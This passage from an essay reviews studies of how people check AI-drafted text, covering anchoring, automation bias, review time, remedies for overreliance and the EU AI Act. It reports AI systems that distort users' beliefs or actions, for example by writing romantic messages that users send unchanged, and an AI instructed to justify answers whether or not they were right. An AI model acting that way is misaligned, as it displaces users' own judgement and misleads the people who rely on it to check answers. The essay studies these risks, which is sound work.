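A group of experts with plenty of time can change a draft a great deal. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists used Google's Gemini to write a report on whether a major system of Atlantic currents is becoming unstable. Gemini produced an outline and then a full draft. The scientists revised them over five weeks, and Gemini made many of the changes they asked for.

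The researchers compared the draft with the final report sentence by sentence. Of the draft's 131 sentences, 123 (93.9%) had a counterpart in the final report. Of the final report's 288 sentences, 168 (58.3%) had no counterpart in the draft. The scientists therefore kept nearly all of Gemini's topics but wrote most of the report themselves.

The paper counts a draft sentence as retained if the final text has a sentence on the same theme, even if the two disagree. For example, it counts a draft sentence that recommended refining the statistical warning signs of a collapse. The scientists changed this to recommend moving beyond purely statistical warning signs, because they are prone to false alarms. They also contradicted Gemini's claim of a full scientific consensus that the currents are weakening, and lowered the confidence that humans are responsible from "medium" to "low". Paul left these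 kinds of judgement alone.

The draft's outline may have influenced the scientists more than its wording. They kept the themes of 81 of its 82 sentences, which could mean that Gemini had covered the subject well or that the draft's structure limited what they considered. When asked whether the draft had anchored them, four agreed, three disagreed and six were neutral. People are poor judges of whether they have been anchored, and the study had no comparison group that started without AI. The 13 scientists also co-wrote the paper with Google employees.

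The experts logged about 46 hours in total and estimated that the work would normally have taken 100 to 200, a large saving if the estimate is right. Those 46 hours still amount to about 35 minutes for every 100 words of the finished report, whereas doctors at UC San Diego typically spent a minute or two on a whole message.

### Sending the AI's words unchanged

People also use AI for personal messages, where no employer requires a review. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by outside researchers and Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for cases where Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with its own judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values.

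In the most extreme conversations about relationships, users repeatedly asked what they should say. The AI wrote complete romantic messages for them, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Users accepted the messages with few or no changes, then came back for the next one, sometimes over more than 50 exchanges.

Unlike the court cases, these examples come with reported rates. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. The second rate would mean about 250 conversations with distorted actions in the sample. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, an unofficial summary, gives a rate of roughly 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements. Mild cases were much more common, and rates were higher in conversations about relationships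 and lifestyle.

These rates measure severe potential for harm across all kinds of conversation, not how often people send an AI's text unchanged, which is probably far more common and usually harmless. A chat log is also not proof that a message misrepresented its sender, since the sender may have adopted the AI's words because they fit. Users' own reactions aren't conclusive either, as The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* notes that affected users at first rated these conversations positively.

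### What a signature certifies

Professional rules deal with faulty drafts mainly by holding a person responsible for them. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, found that the documents agree most clearly that clinicians should verify the output, but differ on what they should look for. At UC San Diego, the software added a line to replies that started from a draft, stating that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. The line appeared by default, whether the doctor had rewritten the draft or only glanced at it.

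A full review can use up the time the draft was supposed to save. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors changed only about 8% of AI-drafted reports but did not feel they had saved much time. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox". However good the drafts were, the doctors still had to check everything because they were responsible for it. The study covered only three doctors and 24 cases, so it describes the problem better than it measures its size.

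Suppose Nadia, a doctor, sees 20 patients a day and her clinic allows three minutes to finish each note, or an hour in all. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that pace, Nadia needs 90 minutes. She can stay late, review about 13 notes properly and sign the other seven unread, or skim all 20. Her signature certifies the same thing in each case. If a patient comes to harm, the rules hold Nadia responsible, although the clinic set the three-minute limit. Having the clinic share the responsibility seems fairer, and also more useful because only the clinic can change the schedule.

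The clinic could reply that Nadia would also make mistakes if she had three minutes and an empty page, and that she might write two lines and leave out more than the AI does. This is a good reply, and a planted-error study can't refute it without a group working unaided. The puzzles about medicines for aliens, the ten-minute essays and the pathology experiment do compare work with and without AI under the same deadline. AI advice clearly helped with the puzzles. In the other two, starting with AI or seeing its estimate seemed to make up for some of the lost time, but the differences were not significant.

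For professional drafts, the comparison is mostly missing. None of the following studies of messages and notes gave doctors the same few minutes with and without a draft and then counted the errors they signed. Chen and colleagues collected replies that doctors wrote alone, but reported the risk of harm only for the AI's drafts. The Stanford and San Diego studies compared time, not errors, and Buck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human-only baseline. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* reports an evaluation in which people wrote better notes than AI scribes did, but Nadia's clinic needs to know how the notes she writes in a hurry compare with AI notes she corrects in a hurry.

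## What helps people keep their own judgement, and at what cost in time?

If Nadia's clinic told her to check every note more carefully without giving her extra time, she would have to stay even later or leave more notes unread. Evaluations of a remedy for overreliance should therefore measure how many wrong suggestions people still accept, how many correct ones they still use, and how many minutes the remedy adds.

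An experiment on whether people keep their own judgement has to measure how often they accept an AI's correct suggestions as well as its wrong ones. Suppose a doctor accepts 60% of the wrong suggestions and 90% of the correct ones. If she starts rejecting a quarter of all suggestions at random and judges the rest as before, she will accept only 45% of the wrong ones, but also only 67.5% of the correct ones. An experiment that counted only the wrong suggestions would show an improvement, even though she is no better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

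### Making people stop and think

Much of this research goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), which tested "cognitive forcing functions". These are steps that interrupt a quick decision, such as making people wait for the AI's suggestion, ask for it, or answer first themselves. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these steps than when they were shown a suggestion and an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Late access to a chatbot works similarly, and it made the 30-minute essays in Zhi and colleagues' study less one-sided.

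Delaying AI advice, or requiring people to give their own answer first, can make them accept less of the advice whether it is right or wrong, according to earlier research cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

### Asking for a reason

A newer forcing step, which asked people to write a reason for each decision, did better. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had university students write a short proposal for a data analysis, then gave each student eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed, such as one that cited an invented theory and another that recommended irrelevant data. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 64 to also write a brief reason each time.

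| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and about as many sound ones. They accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, but this could easily be due to chance, and the data are also compatible with a small fall. Still, these students became better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, which rejecting suggestions at random would not achieve.

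Among students who did not accept every suggestion, giving reasons took about three minutes longer, or 22 seconds per suggestion. On average, giving reasons kept about one of the four flawed suggestions out of each student's proposal. Keeping out one flawed suggestion is worth three minutes, but half of the suggestions in this experiment were flawed. If only one in 20 were flawed and students caught the same share of them, keeping one out would take about half an hour of writing reasons. People may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

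In the same experiment, extra clicks alone seem to have made little difference. A third group of 62 students could accept all eight suggestions with one choice, as many commercial tools allow, and 32% did so. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but gave no reasons, 31% accepted all eight. A technical fault prevented Tao and colleagues from comparing which individual suggestions the third group would have chosen.

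Many of the reasons students gave were weak. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote only a few words, such as "worth adding", and some gave the same reason repeatedly. Of the 24 students who rejected the invented theory because it contradicted or had nothing to do with their hypothesis, 18 gave no other reason, so they would presumably also have rejected a real theory that challenged their view. Only 14 students mentioned that the theory might be false.

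It is also unclear why giving reasons helped. Students may have benefited from explaining themselves, from spending longer on the task, or from the hint that some suggestions deserved doubt. A comparison group that spent the same time writing something unrelated would help separate these explanations. The researchers did not measure whether the revised proposals were better.

If Paul had to give a reason for keeping "solid", he might realise that he had none, or he might write "fair summary" and move on. Having to give reasons would not remind him of the training Ruth gave her colleagues, because the draft did not mention it. Busy professionals may also resist the extra work. Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which ophthalmologists disliked having to justify certain decisions because it added steps.

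### Planning before the AI writes

Another approach is to have people make some of the judgement calls before the AI writes a draft. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, 297 workers each wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working. For the first brief, about half of them had to plan in two panels before the AI produced a draft. In the first panel, they stated their message, audience and intended result. In the second, they chose from options for the analysis, structure and points to consider. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

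| | With planning panels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on second brief, no panels for anyone | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Mental load during first brief (1–10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Remembered first topic three days later | 65% | 46% |

Planning added more than 11 minutes to the first brief. The planning group did better on both briefs, but how much better depends on who judged them. An LLM that saw the texts without formatting rated the planning group's briefs less than 0.1 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters, who read about a fifth of the briefs, rated them more than 0.4 points higher, but they saw the formatting, and people who had planned used more headings. The advantage on the second brief is encouraging because both groups spent the same time on it. If the habit lasts, the extra 11 minutes would mostly be time spent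 learning, rather than time added to every document. But participants wrote the second brief in the same session, so nobody knows whether the habit lasts.

The memory result is less certain because only 159 people answered the follow-up survey. Remembering a topic is also much easier than remembering which judgements one approved.

People who planned rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control, so they might skip the panels if they could. Many wanted to avoid specifying the work at all. On the second brief, 40% of all participants pasted much of the task's wording as an instruction, even though the best briefs could earn a £20 bonus.

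The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment does not show whether planning helps people reject wrong suggestions. In Paul's appraisal of Ruth, the first panel might have made him decide on a verdict before the assistant offered "solid". The second panel is riskier because the AI wrote the options in it. If Paul chose from a list of Ruth's achievements that left out the training, his plan would have the same omission.

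### Showing people how much they hand over

People who misjudge how much work they give to an AI might change their behaviour if they saw a record of it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues tested this in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) with 704 adults who practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without AI. During practice, most had an assistant that gave hints by default and a complete answer only on request.

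After each practice problem, some participants read a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice and what to notice next. The message did not tell them to use the assistant less. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no help or only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. Another group got both the messages and the points.

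| Group | Problems where people asked for the complete answer | Right answers on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with messages | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The messages reduced requests for complete answers (odds ratio 0.47) and improved test results (odds ratio 1.51). Both effects were significant in the preregistered one-sided tests but would narrowly miss significance in the more usual two-sided tests. People still asked for complete answers, but the messages seem to have interrupted the habit. After requesting one complete answer, people requested the next one 56% of the time with the messages and 70% of the time without them.

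The points had no significant effect on requests for complete answers or on test results, but they made people use the assistant less overall. On problems where they used it, people in the points group asked for the complete answer 63% of the time, compared with 51% in the group that got only the messages. The points seem to have discouraged asking for help of any kind. They had no cash value, so the result is weak evidence about whether paying people would work. Shaw and Nave's combination of payment and instant feedback did help people override faulty answers.

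This experiment can't show whether such messages help people catch errors, because it was about learning and the assistant was built to give correct answers. Maier and colleagues don't report how long the messages took to read. Fractions suit this kind of feedback because the software can detect when someone asks for the answer. An equivalent message for Paul might say that the assistant had chosen the verdict, the main achievement and the criticism. That would be more specific than a general warning about AI, but nobody has tested it on drafts.

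### Source passages or another AI's opinion

What a tool shows beside an AI's answer can also help people check it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 70% of the answers were correct. A third of the participants could consult the full article, another third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the rest saw an explanation by an LLM.

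People accepted 71.5% of answers with the full article, 64.7% with the passages and 86.5% with the LLM's explanation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but that hides a large difference in the kind of mistake they made. The published averages make it possible to estimate how often each group accepted correct and wrong answers:

| Support | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Seconds per answer |
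|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 26% | 91% | 46 |
| Three passages | 19% | 84% | 33 |
| LLM explanation | 60% | 98% | 25 |

People given the LLM's explanation judged each answer about 20 seconds faster than people given the full article, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong answers and were just as confident as the other groups. People given the passages were 13 seconds faster than those given the full article and accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more correct ones. Part of the passages' apparent advantage therefore came from people being more sceptical in general, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm an answer.

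The experiment tested the LLM's explanations under unfavourable conditions. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had actually instructed that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. A tool that argued both sides might do less harm. But many products let people ask an AI why its answer is right, and this result suggests that people shouldn't count the reply as a check.

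The kind of support made little difference for simple facts but more for lists and summaries, where people judged answers more accurately with the full article than with the LLM's explanation. They also tended to do better with the article than with the passages, though that difference could be due to chance. These results are a concern for AI drafts, which are closer to summaries than to single facts. The software chose passages that resembled the answer. For Ruth's appraisal, it would have found emails about the billing migration, which would have confirmed the draft's sentence about it without showing what the draft left out.

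Irons and colleagues also excluded responses where participants had apparently not used the support, and replaced people who did this repeatedly. The results therefore measure how well each kind of support works for people who open it, which someone in a hurry may never do.

### Marking what the AI is unsure about

A tool can show how uncertain the AI is instead of supplying evidence. Atlassian's "early draft" label did something similar for a whole document. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three more precise displays. Its 192 participants saw eight difficult medical questions with fixed answers from an LLM, half of which were wrong. They could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept each answer.

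One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, and a third saw the less certain words shaded in red. The last group saw no uncertainty information.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| One score | 66% | No significant change | 62% |
| Score for each step | 67% | 32% | 65% |
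| Shaded words | 73% | No significant change | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy or changed the time people took. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often and did not make them more cautious. The paper gives two sets of figures for this increase. Agreement with right answers rose by about 6 points in both, while agreement with wrong answers rose by about 6 points in one and 11 in the other.

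People who saw scores for each step did not agree with the AI more often, and they were less confident in their own answers, but they opened fewer links and made fewer web searches. They may have treated the diagram as a check the AI had already done. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that it let people assess reliability without outside sources, but if so, it did not help them reach better answers.

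A display is only as useful as the uncertainty estimates behind it, and LLMs often assign high confidence to wrong answers. The researchers kept this flaw to reflect current systems. The three displays also differed in their graphics and in how they calculated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences between them.

Word shading is particularly weak on judgement calls because it reflects how likely the model was to produce each word. "Solid" might turn red because "strong" was nearly as likely, which Paul would want to know, but "delivered" might turn red for the same reason when the alternative was "completed", which makes no difference. The shading would not show him the missing training.

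### Emergency decisions against the clock

Most of the remedies so far require some spare time. Mastrianni and colleagues tested decision support with people who had very little. Thirty-five clinicians from six health systems worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children, based on real patients. For each case, they listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to decide whether the child needed treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

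In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a display collected the key facts as the report went on. In the rest, the same display did this and, when the report ended, added a risk estimate and a recommendation on each of the two treatments. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

Clinicians made better decisions with both facts and recommendations than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With facts alone, the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98). But the two kinds of support did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not prove that adding recommendations is better than giving facts alone. Neither kind slowed decisions.

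Clinicians who had already chosen an answer when a recommendation appeared mostly kept it, even when the AI could have corrected them. In the paper's counts, they switched to the correct answer in 15 of the 66 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, which works out to a RAIR of 0.23. They kept their correct answer in 29 of the 31 cases where the AI was wrong, an RSR of 0.94. This tendency to keep their own answers fits Cao and colleagues' finding that people follow an AI less when they have little time for the final decision.

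It also makes the benefit of the recommendations harder to explain. In a third of the decisions, the clinicians had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Final answers that they chose during the report were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% in cases with facts alone, although the displays were identical up to that point. Some clinicians corrected early mistakes after seeing a recommendation, but too few did so to explain the whole gap. Chance may also have contributed.

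The clinicians were specialists making a familiar kind of decision, and they started with the patient rather than a finished text. Their resistance to wrong advice may not carry over to someone who has to approve an AI draft in 30 seconds.

### Eighty minutes a day

An employer can also decide how much checking to ask for and schedule time for it. Suppose a clinic nurse sends patients 40 AI-drafted replies a day. Checking each one for two minutes takes 80 minutes. If her schedule allows only 20 minutes, she has 30 seconds per message, even if the clinic's policy calls for careful review.

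Leila could save time by checking only drafts that involve a consequential judgement, such as how urgent a symptom is or whether to change a medicine. Suppose she spends 10 seconds per message picking these out and finds 10 a day. Suppose also that two of the 40 drafts contain a serious error, which is close to the rate Taylor and colleagues found in AI-drafted notes. Finally, suppose that on average 1.5 of those two drafts are among the 10 she picks, and that she finds 60% of errors with a two-minute check.

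| | Check all 40 | Check the 10 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Checking | 80 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total time | 80 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Serious errors caught per day | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Serious errors sent per day | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Checking selectively saves 53 minutes a day compared with checking every draft, and catches three quarters as many errors. It takes about half an hour for each error caught, while checking the other 30 drafts would take nearly three hours for each additional error. The clinic might still want to check them all if the errors could kill someone, but it would need another 53 minutes a day.

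The main danger is that a draft may look routine when the message it answers is urgent. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, the stomach-virus reply looked routine, and only the parent's message pointed to an emergency. If Leila sorted by reading the drafts, she could easily put that one in the routine pile. She should therefore sort by the incoming message, preferably before she sees the draft. An AI could sort faster, but if it misses the urgency when it writes the draft, it may miss it again when it sorts.

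Leila could also check three of the 30 routine drafts at random, which would add six minutes and bring the total to 33 minutes. Under the same assumptions, she would find an error only about once every 33 working days, or nearly seven weeks. Ten nurses doing the same would together find about six errors a month, enough for the clinic to notice which kinds of error the sorting tends to miss.

This method suits messages because most of them are routine. It would save Paul little time, since nearly every sentence in an appraisal involves a judgement that matters to Ruth. With scheduled time, people can check a draft properly, but they also need to know what to compare it with. Atlassian's reviewers spent longer on the polished proposal and still found fewer of its faults.

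### Planted errors as an audit

The clinic could test its checks by occasionally planting an error in a draft and seeing whether staff correct it. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. The clinic's software would have to stop any message that still contained a planted error before it reached a patient, and staff should know that the tests happen.

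Such an audit measures a team's performance more reliably than one person's. If a team catches 14 of 20 planted errors, its rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Leila might see only two planted errors a month, so catching one of them would be very weak evidence of how well she checks drafts. The clinic should also count needless changes to good drafts.

The planted errors should include omissions as well as wrong doses. If the clinic plants only wrong doses, staff may become good at finding those and pay less attention to urgency. Regular tests might even keep staff alert by making errors less rare, but they would also make checking take longer.

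### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", which the article names explicitly.

These duties do not apply yet. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include certain systems in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices.

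Many AI drafts will fall outside the high-risk rules. The list covers systems intended to evaluate workers' performance or students' learning, so it could well include a product that suggests grades or appraisal ratings. It is less clear whether a general assistant becomes high-risk because Paul uses it for an appraisal. Most ordinary emails and meeting summaries would not count.

Knowing about automation bias also helps little by itself. Every student in Tao and colleagues' experiment saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but almost a third of those who did not have to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment, general warnings did not reduce the shift in opinions either.

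The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum time for a review. An employer could argue that a trained person with an override button is enough, even with 30 seconds per case. Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors would give better evidence of effective oversight, provided the employer tested them at their usual working pace.
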